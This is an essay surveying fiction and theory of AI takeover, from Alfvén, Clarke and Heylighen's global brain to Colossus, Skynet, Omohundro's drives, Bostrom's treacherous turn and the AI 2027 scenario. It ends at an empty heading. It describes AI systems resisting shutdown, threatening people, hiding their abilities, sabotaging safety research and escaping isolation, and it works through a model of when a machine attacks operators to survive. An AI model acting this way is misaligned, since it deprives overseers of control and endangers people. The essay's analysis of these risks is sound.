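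In most of these cases people keep some right to overrule the computer. The manager can choose another plan, the convict can appeal and the citizen can vote no. But they would have to check work that no human can follow, so these rights are of very little use. Few people have reason to complain at the time, because the computers do the work better and the world becomes peaceful and prosperous. Some recent writers on AI call this kind of loss of control gradual disempowerment.

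Alfvén's narrator justifies it with a "Sociological Complexity Theorem", which states that organising a modern society is too hard for the human brain, or for any number of brains working together. By the time people have studied their society and decided what to do, new inventions have changed it. The narrator compares this to a three-day weather forecast that takes more than three days to calculate. Dubarle had seen the same difficulty as an obstacle to a governing machine, but Alfvén's narrator treats it as the reason for having one. The theorem doesn't show that computers could keep up, though. Computers also speed up invention, so a society they run may change too fast for them too.

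One day the network stops everywhere. People order food and receive the usual acknowledgement, but no food comes. At first they joke with their neighbours. Within a year most of them are dead of hunger and cold, and survivors are taking axes from museums. As in Forster's story, people depend on the network so heavily that its failure alone kills most of them.

The future historians never establish the cause. On one theory, a central computer sent out a faulty signal that cut off its own electricity, so it could not send a correction. Another theory is that the central computers, which could requisition other computers in an emergency, may have taken the ones that controlled the power supply to work on a smaller fault. In that case the network destroyed itself while attempting a repair, and nobody could have found the danger by looking for hostile intentions. The survivors eventually get the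 computers working again. The narrator writes as the long cooperation between people and machines is about to give way to an age in which the machines dominate completely.

### A brain made of people

In the 1990s a group of researchers looked forward to a similar network and thought it would be good for people. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, founded the Global Brain Group with Goertzel in 1996. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000), he defined the global brain as the intelligent network that all the people on the planet form together with their computers and communication links. No one is in charge of it, and its thinking takes place across all its parts. Herbert Spencer had compared society to an organism in the nineteenth century, and H. G. Wells had later proposed a "world brain", a unified store of knowledge open to everyone.

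Heylighen's network can learn, unlike Clarke's. He and his colleague Johan Bollen had tried a method based on the neuroscience rule that a connection between two neurons gets stronger when they fire in close succession. If a reader opened two web pages one after the other, their system strengthened the link between the pages or created a new one, and links that few people used could disappear. The web would gradually rearrange itself to suit its readers. The system learns only from what people choose to read, so it relies on their judgement.

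He also argued that the global brain could not suddenly decide to stop obeying, because it consists of its users and would cease to exist if they stopped using it. Clarke's engineers have no good reply to this argument. If the network's thoughts are made out of ours, it can't turn against all of us at once.

Heylighen thought the global brain was best compared to a market, which nobody runs and which generally supplies what people want. He admitted that markets also produce booms, busts, inequality and pollution. Governments deal with these through rules, taxes and subsidies, and he thought an international body representing all users could do the same for the global brain.

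The comparison is a good one, but it shows how little control the members of a system may have. Suppose each of a hundred towns around a lake can save £1 million a year by dumping its sewage untreated, and each town's sewage does £20,000 worth of damage to every town, including itself. Whatever the others do, a town that dumps is £980,000 better off than if it treated its sewage. If all of them dump, each saves £1 million but suffers £2 million in damage. The system consists entirely of the towns and has no aims apart from theirs, yet every town gets a result it doesn't want. Any town could stop, but it would be worse off if it stopped alone.

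Heylighen's suggestion that people could stop using the network has the same weakness, because it would work only if they all stopped together. He expected a global brain to form whether or not anyone wanted it, because people and groups who joined would gain such an advantage that the rest would have to imitate them. Williamson's Underhill was in that position once his bank and his customers had gone over to the Humanoids.

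A market also doesn't count people equally. Heylighen wrote that demand is simply what the public collectively desires, but demand is limited to what people can pay for, so a starving man with no money adds nothing to the demand for bread.

Rules can repair much of this. The hundred towns could agree to treat their sewage and fine any town that cheats, provided they understood where the harm comes from and together had enough power to enforce the agreement. Markets usually leave people able to do both, which is why a crash or a polluted lake falls far short of a takeover.

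### Insects, Big Brother and the highway code

Heylighen addressed several popular fears in turn, including one about the Borg, the half-mechanical people of *Star Trek* who share a single mind. He argued that a global brain would need people to think differently, since a network in which everyone made the same choices would be no cleverer than one person. He relied on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says roughly that a system needs as many different responses as it has different problems to deal with. Even an ant colony needs some ants to wander off the trail, or it starves when the food at the end of the trail runs out.

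In *The superorganism*, also from 2000 and on the Principia Cybernetica Web, he used a similar argument against the charge of totalitarianism. Soviet planners gave orders from the top and paid little attention to the results, so they could not work out how many left shoes people needed. He argued that a system that kept adjusting to what people did would avoid this mistake. He also asked whether anyone would rather be a solitary cockroach than a sociable termite.

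These are good reasons to think that a Borg would be badly run, but they are weaker evidence that people would be free, because a system can need people to try many methods without giving them a say in its purpose. A drug company may want its chemists to try a hundred approaches and still decide for itself which disease they work on. Wiener had hoped that human variety would defeat the governing machine, but in Heylighen's network that variety makes the system clever.

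His answer on Big Brother depended on how people built the network. The web's learning method requires only a count of how many people went from one page to another. He proposed a standard that would hide who they were and store each person's preferences on their own computer. He acknowledged that no such standard existed and that many firms were already collecting data about their customers. He wrote that a central database of everyone's browsing would work, but that it fitted the idea poorly and was likely to be only a short-term solution. He was right that surveillance was technically unnecessary, but companies did it anyway because knowing who the customer is helps them sell advertising.

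Heylighen compared the network's rules with traffic rules, under which drivers give up the freedom to use the wrong side of the road and in return can get where they are going. The network would only give advice, which people could take or leave. He expected that they would usually be glad to take it, since it would draw on far more experience than they had. Alfvén's narrator says nearly the same about Proposal No. 1. Heylighen also accepted that the reasons for a recommendation might be too many for one person to grasp, though he thought the system could explain the most important ones. The user's freedom depends a great deal on whether those explanations are honest and whether she has time to read them.

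He most firmly dismissed the oldest fear, that artificial creatures would annihilate humanity, as in stories from Čapek's robots onwards. It seemed "groundless from the point of view of" the global brain, which he said was there to add to people, not replace them. He argued that evolution keeps useful instruments and builds on them, so our descendants would improve the human brain without discarding it, and that machines combined with a brain could do anything better than machines alone. He did think humanity might still destroy itself.

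Evolution also discards organs that were once useful, as when fish living in dark caves lost their eyes. And a human brain doesn't always improve the machine it works with. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person and a program together could beat a program alone. As the programs improved, the person had less to add, and a player who overrules a modern program is usually making a mistake. People may still have good reasons to stay in charge of decisions, but they can't count on remaining necessary to the machines.

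### Whether it would be sane

Some of the enthusiasts had doubts. Goertzel asked whether the global brain would be sane or insane. Peter Russell, whose book had popularised the term "global brain", feared that human society was already behaving like a cancer, which grows at the expense of the body it lives in. Paulo Garrido, writing to one of the researchers' mailing lists, thought that if society turned out to be an organism with a brain, people should probably kill it, because society ought to be a tool for its members.

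Goertzel answered that a network's sanity depended on whether its parts understood one another. He regarded this as a matter of engineering. Designers could watch for trouble and repair it while the network was running, which people can do only very crudely with a human brain. He worried that business might interfere, since the most profitable web mind might not be the sanest.

His definition leaves out how the network treats anyone outside it. An army whose units communicated perfectly would satisfy the definition even while burning down a town. So would a network of programs that understood one another very well but ignored people, and it might be harder to repair than one whose programs misunderstood one another.

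### When software does the thinking

Heylighen's strongest reply is that the network can't escape from people because it is made of them, but this holds only while people do most of its thinking. He already expected software agents, programs that act for a user, to do some of the work by learning what the user liked and searching for suitable pages. The user would still be in charge, because she would decide what to read.

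He went further in answering a question about immortality, writing that an agent that had learned from its user for long enough might behave just as the user would, and could carry on after the user's death as a kind of "ghost". Such an agent could also carry on after its owner chose to leave. If most of the buying, selling and answering on a network took place between agents, the network would keep running even if everybody stopped using it on the same day. It would stop only when somebody shut down the machines or the electricity bill went unpaid, and the agents might be able to pay that bill themselves.

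Such agents could supply several things that Clarke's telephones lacked. They can learn, and they pursue goals that come from their users or their training. They can also act together without anyone planning it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

They may also reduce the variety that Heylighen relied on. When a thousand people each make a decision, their mistakes often differ and partly cancel out. But if nine hundred of them hand the decision to copies of one model, a single fault in its training can push all nine hundred decisions the same way. Using many different models would help, but the variety would then come from the machines, and the network would depend less on people.

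None of this turns a collection of agents into a single mind. Agents working for rival owners may spend most of their time obstructing each other, and owners can switch off their own agents. How much of the thinking people still do also depends on how closely they supervise their agents. A woman who reads her agent's proposals and sometimes refuses one is still doing part of it. If she approves everything because checking takes too long, her approval works like Alfvén's automatic voter.

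Heylighen made an exception to his own reassurance. He distinguished between the global brain in the wide sense, meaning everyone communicating through the network, and in the narrow sense, meaning the software that makes the web more intelligent. He saw no obstacle in principle to software that could monitor and improve itself. But he wrote that if people gave it that ability, they would have to make sure it did not develop in a way they didn't want, and he did not say how they could do this.

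## Computers given the nuclear weapons: Colossus, AM and Skynet

In some Cold War stories, governments deliberately put computers in charge of nuclear weapons. Unlike Clarke's telephone network, which had to seize equipment, these machines can enforce their aims from the start. The British author D. F. Jones gave the fullest account of the dictatorship that might follow in his novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). AM, in a 1967 story by Harlan Ellison, and Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, kill most of humanity instead.

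### Why the President wants a machine

Jones set his novel in the 1990s, in a United States of North America that is still fighting the Cold War. Charles Forbin has spent twelve years leading the design of Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains that will control the country's nuclear missiles. In the opening chapter, he tells the President that Colossus is ready.

The President has good reasons to be pleased. He is tired of being the man who might have to order millions of deaths, and he expects Colossus to take over "the big buck of a mega-million lives" that every president since Roosevelt has carried. His government also thinks an unemotional machine will be safer than a frightened person. He expects Colossus to end the Cold War, because a Soviet leader might hope that an American president would lose his nerve after an attack, but could not hope that a computer would. A threat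 deters only people who know about it, so the President plans to declassify everything at once and show the world the diagrams on television.

The same reasoning explains why nobody can switch Colossus off. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quotes the President's announcement that "no human being can touch Colossus". If an American official could stop the machine, a Soviet agent might bribe or kidnap him, or Soviet leaders might bet that he would stop it out of pity. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* finds the film's plot very believable except on this point, since engineers would surely have kept a way to unplug the machine. That is a fair complaint, but any off switch would have made the threat a little less convincing. The engineers could have compromised on a switch that needed several people in different places, much as real missile crews need two officers to launch,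 but Forbin and the President don't discuss this option.

Forbin has doubts, though he can't justify them very well. He reminds the President of new insecticides that killed the red mite's predators but not the mite, so the army had to burn the mites off farmland with flame-throwers. People could at least withdraw the insecticides, he says, but with Colossus "there is no way of walking back."

Forbin is also uneasy about the last safety test. Researchers had concluded that Colossus could check itself better than they could, so it examined itself for three days and nights and was satisfied. Such a test might well find a bad circuit, but it would be useless against a machine with its own plans. The President replies that they have been paying for a better brain, and orders Forbin to activate it.

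*Colossus*, a page about the film on the University of Southern California's website, calls the film's President "bizarrely complacent". The novel's President is easier to understand because, as Jones writes, he longs so much to be rid of the responsibility that he cannot see any objection.

### "There is another system"

Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has built its own defence computer, Guardian, which the CIA had missed, and asks for a line to it. Forbin hadn't expected Colossus to ask for anything, but he supports the request because watching an enemy's defences is part of Colossus's job. Both governments agree, partly in the hope of learning what the other side's machine can do.

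The computers start by exchanging simple arithmetic, but soon move on to mathematics and scientific theories that no human can follow. The two leaders realise that the machines may also be sharing military secrets, and agree to cut the link. The computers demand it back. When the leaders refuse, each machine fires a missile at the other's country, and neither will shoot down the incoming missile until the link is restored.

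The leaders give in too late to save everyone. In the novel, the computers stop both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands. In the film, Colossus stops the missile heading for Texas, but the American missile destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. The Soviet government tells the press that a meteorite hit the town, and the Americans describe their launch as a test that went wrong.

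In the film's final broadcast, Colossus explains why it killed thousands of people over a data link. RetroZap's *Colossus* quotes part of the broadcast: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war." Strange Horizons interprets the whole takeover as the pursuit of that object. People start wars, so a machine that must prevent war has to control people. Colossus needs the link because it can restrain only one side by itself, while the two machines together can restrain both. On this reading, Colossus has a misspecified objective, because its builders forgot to specify that they wanted to stay in charge.

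SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* takes the other view, that the computer develops ambitions of its own. Colossus's plans to cure disease and end famine fit that view a little better, though ending famine could also prevent wars. The killings fit either view, since firing a missile at a disobedient city doesn't start a war if nobody can fire back. The difference matters to a designer because better instructions might have prevented the disaster if the objective was at fault, but no instructions would have helped if Colossus outgrew its objective.

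The two computers then announce that they have become one. (The University of Southern California page says that Colossus destroys Guardian, but in the broadcast the machine speaks for both.) Either government might have tried to use one computer against the other, but the merger removes that option. Good had imagined American and Russian machines holding a summit and joining up, and the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* includes a similar deal between American and Chinese systems.

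### Why people obey it

The merged computer calls itself World Control, offers humanity peace and threatens to kill anyone who disobeys. All The Tropes' *Colossus* quotes the offer as "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death".

A general who captured a missile base and made the same speech would have trouble convincing anyone. He would need other officers to launch the missiles, and they might arrest him instead. He would have to sleep, and to live somewhere an enemy could bomb. He would also be threatening to destroy the country he hoped to rule. If the residents of a defiant city of a million thought there was a one in a hundred chance that he would fire, they would be risking 10,000 lives on average, and brave residents might accept that.

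Colossus sits inside a mountain with its own power supply and launches its missiles itself, and no government has an arsenal left to use against it. It has already fired over a smaller matter. A city of a million people that defies it risks losing nearly all of them.

Colossus's worst threat, to kill everyone, is also more believable than a human ruler's, because a dictator wants subjects, while an instruction to prevent war would be satisfied if nobody were left to fight. Colossus still needs people to service the missiles and build it a larger computer on the Isle of Wight (Crete in the film), so it would lose their labour by killing everyone. But it never has to go that far, because it can destroy one city at a time.

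The missiles also let Colossus force armed people to obey it, so it can run a police state without building robots. In the film, it decides that Dr Kuprin, Guardian's designer, is no longer needed. It threatens to destroy Moscow unless Soviet agents shoot him, and they do. An agent who would have refused a tyrant's order to murder a scientist might obey this one with a fairly clear conscience, since refusing would kill millions.

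Forbin sees that the missiles are its only real power, and that people have to take them away. While technicians service the warheads, they are to replace the triggers with harmless copies, a job that the film's governments expect to take three years. Colossus watches Forbin day and night, so he and a colleague, Cleo Markham, pretend to be lovers in order to talk in private. (In the film they don't have to pretend for long.)

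The plan was unlikely to work, because a few working missiles would be enough to hold the world hostage. If the technicians had a 99% chance of tampering with each missile unnoticed, their chance of doing this to all of a thousand missiles would be about 1 in 23,000. In the novel, Colossus explodes a warhead they have tampered with, then punishes the country by firing a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. In the film, it lets the work go on for a while, then detonates two missiles in their silos during its broadcast so that people will learn from experience.

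Asimov's Machines hid what they were doing, but Colossus defends its rule openly. It tells Forbin that freedom is an illusion and that people are better off ruled by a machine than by each other. That may be true for people under the worst dictators, but many people live under governments they can vote out. Colossus finally tells Forbin that he will come to love it. The film ends with his reply, "Never!", but Jones's novel then repeats the word with a question mark.

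### AM and the uses of hatred

Ellison published "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" in the magazine *IF* in March 1967. In the story, a third world war becomes too complicated for people to manage, so America, Russia and China each build an underground computer to run it. One day the system becomes conscious, links its parts together and kills everyone except four men and a woman. It calls itself AM. The letters once stood for Allied Mastercomputer, but the machine also takes them as the verb in "I think, therefore I am". When the story begins, AM has been keeping the five survivors alive and torturing them for 109 years.

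AM hates human beings because they gave it a mind but no way to use it except to fight. It can't go anywhere or belong anywhere. It is even more clearly a criminal than Čapek's robots, because it enjoys torturing its victims.

AM's hatred explains the torture much better than it explains the extermination. Each of the three computers already had orders to kill a large part of humanity on behalf of the rest, so to kill everyone they only had to stop distinguishing friends from enemies. Hatred is what keeps the last five people alive. An indifferent computer would have had no reason to spare them and would have killed them 109 years earlier.

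AM's hatred also means that the survivors can deprive it of something by dying, which they could not do to an indifferent machine. In an ice cavern, Ted, the narrator, sees that death is the one escape AM has not thought to block. He and Ellen kill the other three with spears of ice, and then he kills her. AM stops him before he can kill himself and turns him into a soft, slow creature with no mouth, but it has lost four of its five victims for good.

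Ellison attributes AM's hatred to its frustrated wish to wander, a motive that is sympathetic but implausible. Like the hunger of Clarke's network, the wish has no explained origin, and AM's builders are unlikely to have given it one deliberately. Ellison gives AM a prisoner's feelings because he needs a torturer for the story.

### Skynet and the off switch

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) explains Skynet in only a few lines. Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, says that defence computers "hooked into everything" became intelligent and "decided our fate in a microsecond". He says they saw all people as a threat, including those on their own side, but doesn't explain what the threat was.

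In the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet takes over America's strategic defence from human decision-makers on 4 August 1997 and learns very quickly. On 29 August it becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet launches missiles at Russia because it knows that Russia will fire back and destroy its enemies at home. An essay published by the digital art organisation Rhizome quotes the screenplay's opening narration, which puts the dead at three billion, about half of the people alive in 1997.

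The scheme is clever because Skynet controls only one country's missiles but can use Russia's too, without the cooperation Colossus needed from Guardian to command both arsenals.

None of this requires hatred. Suppose that a machine cares about only one thing, whether it will still be running afterwards. If it does nothing, its operators will shut it down with probability *s*, so it survives with probability 1 − *s*. If it attacks, it succeeds with probability *q*, and if the attack fails they shut it down for certain. It will therefore attack when

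*q* > 1 − *s*.

Suppose the operators have decided to shut the machine down, so *s* is 0.9, and an attack would probably fail, so *q* is 0.3. The machine has a 10% chance of survival if it does nothing and a 30% chance if it attacks, so it attacks. If the operators are content with it and *s* is only 0.1, doing nothing gives it a 90% chance, so it doesn't attack, even though its feelings about people and the attack's chance of success are the same as before.

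The operators in the film therefore set off the attack by trying to prevent it, but leaving Skynet running would not necessarily have been safer. If contented operators have a 10% chance of shutting the machine down each year, it has a 28% chance of lasting twelve years if it does nothing, which is worse than its 30% chance if it attacks. A machine that looks twelve years ahead would therefore attack these operators too. They would do better to keep *q* close to zero, and the obvious way is not to connect the machine to the missiles.

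The result depends entirely on the machine's wish to keep running. If it values that at *V*, doing nothing is worth (1 − *s*)*V* to it and attacking is worth *qV*. If *V* is zero, both are worth nothing whatever the probabilities are, so the machine has no reason to attack even when shutdown is certain. Even a slight reluctance to hurt anyone would then make it prefer to do nothing.

A machine could also want to survive and still be safe, provided it minded hurting people enough. If the harm done by an attack counts against attacking by an amount *H*, whether or not the attack succeeds, the machine attacks only when (*q* + *s* − 1)*V* is greater than *H*. With *s* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.3, it attacks only if *H* is less than a fifth of *V*. A machine that cared about the deaths it would cause even a quarter as much as it cared about its own survival would therefore let its operators shut it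 down.

Asimov's Machines protected themselves so that they could go on doing their job, but that doesn't explain very well why Skynet would want to stay switched on. Its job was to defend the United States, and it gets the United States destroyed. Either someone had stated the job very badly, perhaps as removing all threats, or Skynet had come to value its own survival above its work, though the film doesn't explain how.

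The model also leaves out a machine's options other than attacking or waiting. It might hide, copy itself elsewhere or bargain, as Colossus does. If threats are more likely to work than a war, a machine that cares only about its survival should prefer them, and it would keep the engineers who run its power stations alive. Reese says that even Skynet's machines kept some prisoners alive to load bodies into the disposal units.

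### False alarms

No government is known to have given a computer sole control of its nuclear weapons, but computers have falsely reported attacks several times.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on alert, and fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without him aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of missiles. Test data that simulated an attack had got into the live warning system.

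A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next alarms, on 3 and 6 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command centres to show that the lines were working. These had the same form as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Bomber crews started their engines before officers worked out that the numbers made no sense.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and the ground radars detected nothing. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust. Petrov had no authority to launch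 anything, and his superiors might have had their own doubts, so newspapers exaggerate a little when they call him the man who saved the world, as they often have. But if he had trusted the satellites, he would have told his superiors that an attack was under way, at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War.

None of these machines had a mind or an aim, and they are closer to Forster's Machine than to Skynet. The people on duty prevented disaster by checking the computer's warnings against other information. A computer could be programmed to do the same, and might do it better than a tired officer at night. But its designer would have to foresee which checks were needed, and nobody had foreseen that sunlight on clouds could cause a false alarm.

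### *WarGames* and computer security

The film *WarGames* opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983, less than four months before Petrov's alarm. In it, some missile crews refuse to turn their keys during a surprise drill, so officials replace them with a computer. A teenager looking for unreleased video games dials into it by accident and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. NORAD's screens show the game as a real Soviet attack, much as they had shown the test data in 1979. The computer is trying to win the game and has no malice toward anyone. It keeps playing after the boy hangs up, and to win it has to find the real launch codes.

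The people in the film save themselves by having the computer play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that neither side can win if both play well. It then runs through every nuclear war it can think of, finds no winner there either, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play." Wiener had worried in 1960 that a learning machine trained on war games would win them while sacrificing the nation. The film's computer goes further than Wiener expected and works out that the game is a bad one, but only because its idea of winning happens to allow for a draw.

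President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on the weekend it opened. A few days later he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the President thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed directive NSDD-145, the first national policy on the security of government computers. Congress, where members had also discussed the film, passed a law against computer break-ins the same year.

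The directive gave the National Security Agency a leading part in protecting computers, including some civilian ones. Congress thought this was too much power for a spy agency and passed a law in 1987 that gave responsibility for civilian systems to another department. All of these measures dealt with break-ins by modem, like the boy's in *WarGames*. The directive did not address the film's other warning, which was against replacing the missile crews with a computer.

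### Perimeter, the "dead hand"

Soviet engineers were meanwhile building the closest thing to Colossus that is known to have existed. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if a surprise attack had killed its leaders. People in the West call it the dead hand. According to former Soviet officers, it works in these steps:

1. In a crisis, the high command switches the system on.
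2. Its sensors look for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they find any, the system checks whether it can still reach the high command.
4. If it can't, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers decide to go ahead, they fire special rockets, which fly across the country and broadcast the launch order to the remaining missiles.

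Soviet planners had considered a version without the officers but rejected it. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

Perimeter may have made an accidental war less likely. A leader who has a few minutes to decide whether an alarm is genuine will be tempted to fire before he loses his missiles. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can wait to find out. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system did nothing to deter an American attack. Jones's President understood that a deterrent has to be made public, and he presented Colossus to television reporters with diagrams.

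The officers in the bunker are the system's human control, but by the time the decision reaches them, they can't talk to their commanders and know about the explosions only from the sensors. They could still refuse to fire, but unlike Petrov, who could check his satellites against the radar, they would have very little to base a refusal on.

### Promises to keep people in control

Several governments have now promised not to let computers decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use them. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people should keep control of the decision itself. The following month Biden signed a defence act that makes it American policy that AI must not compromise the need for human action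 in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Russia has not joined the other four countries in making such a commitment.

In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia voted against it. No treaty in force in 2026 requires a nuclear power to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and none provides for inspectors to check. Inspection would be hard because software that advises an officer can look much the same as software that replaces him.

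The promises rule out Colossus as Jones described it, with the President giving up his authority on live television, but they rule out less of what led up to it. The agreement between Biden and Xi covers the decision but not the warnings and advice a president would base it on. The American, British and French wording is better because it also covers the information. But a ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to America, and a president might have less than ten minutes to decide. If an AI system has sorted the radar data, estimated the size of the attack and ranked the possible replies, the president can reject its advice but will hardly have time to check whether it is right.

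His officers may also be less inclined to doubt the computer than Petrov was to doubt his satellite system, which he distrusted partly because it was new and had been rushed into service. An officer whose computer has been right every day for ten years has much less reason to doubt it, and may have no independent radar to check it against.

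## Later accounts of AI takeover compared with the older ones

In many of the older stories, the author gives the machine its power or its motive as a premise. The President gives Colossus control of the missiles, and Skynet wants to stay switched on. Since about 2000, philosophers and computer scientists have started with a machine that has neither weapons nor malice, and have tried to show why it might take over anyway.

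### Why a harmless goal might not be harmless

The result of the arithmetic for Skynet depended entirely on *V*, the value the machine puts on staying switched on. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gave a general reason to expect *V* to be above zero. A machine can't pursue its goal while it is off, so staying on helps it whatever the goal is.

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, disputed the assumption that an AI with a harmless goal would be harmless. His example was a chess-playing robot. Without precautions, he argued, it would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Extra computing power would help it find better moves. It would also guard its goal against change, because it would judge any change by its current goal, and a robot reprogrammed to play draughts would win fewer games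 of chess. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning behaviour that will appear unless designers counteract it. Most later writers call them instrumental goals.

How much reason a machine has to stay on depends on how much its running helps achieve its goal. Suppose the chess robot would win 900 games this year if it kept running and none if it didn't. Staying on is then worth 900 games to it. But if a delivery robot's owner has an identical spare ready, the same parcels will arrive either way, so a robot whose only goal is to get the parcels delivered has almost no reason to avoid being switched off. An AI system that runs as thousands of copies is more like the delivery robot. Shutting down one copy does little to hinder its goal, although shutting down all of them may hinder it a great deal.

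*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critical blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, sums up the danger in Omohundro's account as goals that always justify the means. That description doesn't fit an ordinary chess program, which chooses among legal moves and has no information about plugs or data centres. To have Omohundro's drives, a machine must have information about the world beyond the board, be able to act in it, and have a goal that more resources would keep helping it achieve. A machine with the goal of winning as many games as possible would meet that last condition, and would have much more reason to take over a data centre than one whose goal was to win a single game by six o'clock.

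Mark Waser, another AI researcher, replied in 2008 that highly intelligent machines should tend towards ethical behaviour, because cooperation is useful for almost any goal too. This gives rough equals a good reason to treat each other well, but it gives a much stronger party little reason to do so. Butler had seen the same problem, since his case for kind machines depended on their needing people.

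### Bostrom's singleton, and the AI that waits

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, connected these drives with world rule. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that the agency at the top of a singleton would be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain. Under this definition, the agency could be a democratic world government, a human dictator, or Colossus after its merger with Guardian.

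In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine might make itself a singleton, a single agent in control of the world, against its developers' wishes. He held that intelligence and final aims can vary independently, so a machine wouldn't become kind merely by becoming more intelligent. A highly intelligent AI could still have making paperclips as its only aim. It would then have reason to get rid of people, because they might switch it off and because they use materials that it could turn into paperclips.

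Bostrom divided a possible takeover into four phases:

1. Researchers build an AI that still needs their help to improve.
2. The AI becomes better at designing AI than they are, and improves itself very quickly, as Good had predicted.
3. It makes plans in secret, hides its abilities, and acquires money, computers and helpers.
4. It drops the secrecy once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it.

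Bostrom called the change from good behaviour to open hostility the treacherous turn. Skynet fights as soon as its operators panic, even though it can't be sure of winning. Bostrom's AI would behave so well that nobody wanted to switch it off, and attack only when it was almost certain to succeed. In the terms used for Skynet, it keeps *s* low while *q* rises.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, holds the same view. MIRI's *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* predicts that a superintelligence would do nothing to alarm anyone until it was confident that a first strike would succeed. An essay on the philosophy site IAI, *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, points out that a machine that doesn't age can wait a long time. But waiting is also risky for the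 machine, because its developers may replace it or another company may build a rival.

The treacherous turn makes good behaviour hard to interpret. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that its new AI is hostile. If a hostile AI would pass every test as reliably as a friendly one, passing a thousand tests leaves the chance at 50%. But if a hostile AI would fail 1% of tests, it would have only about a 37% chance of passing a hundred in a row, and doing so would lower the company's estimate to about 27%. Testing can therefore provide useful evidence even about an AI that is good at deception, as long as it sometimes fails.

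### The race ending of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes such a takeover with names and dates. It has two endings, and people lose control in the one called "the race."

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI mainly to speed up AI research. By September 2027 it has a system called Agent-4, which runs as 300,000 copies thinking about 50 times as fast as people. Good had said little about what might slow such a process, but in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario the copies have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, so they speed up progress only about fiftyfold.

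In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-4 has not absorbed the rules OpenBrain wrote for it. Its training mostly rewarded completing difficult tasks, and it comes to want to keep doing AI research, grow in knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It cares about human wishes roughly as much as most people care about the wishes of insects. A single copy doesn't mind being switched off, because this happens constantly and the others carry on, but the group tries to preserve itself.

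OpenBrain's researchers then find that Agent-4's work on some safety problems improves when they add random noise to the model, which suggests that it has been using some of its intelligence to spoil that work. Someone leaks the researchers' memo about this to the New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, while the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue.

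Agent-4 designs its own successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. The 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a memory and work almost as one mind. Agent-5 gains influence through ordinary lobbying and excellent advice, until senior officials talk to it for hours a day. It waits because, although a coup might already succeed, people could probably still shut it down.

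In 2028 Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrible new weapons, while DeepCent's AI tells the Chinese the same about America. Both countries hand new industrial zones over to their AIs, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two sides make peace and agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but it actually carries out a bargain between the two AIs, and it has no rival. By 2030 it has run out of room and people are in its way. It kills most of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

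Kokotajlo and colleagues offered this as one possible future, and thought that AI might improve up to about five times faster or slower than they described. Their group, the AI Futures Project, reported in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the measurable kinds of progress had so far run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the superintelligence that the scenario dates to December 2027 would arrive around the middle of 2029. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the forecasters moved their dates slightly earlier. These checks cover only the speed of progress and don't test whether a real Agent-4 would turn against its makers.

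A long story can also feel more probable than it is. In the scenario's other ending, the company confirms that Agent-4 is working against it and shuts it down. If one path to takeover required six events, each with a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all six would be only about 12%. But a takeover could happen in many other ways, so a low chance for one path doesn't mean that a takeover is unlikely.

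### Sable

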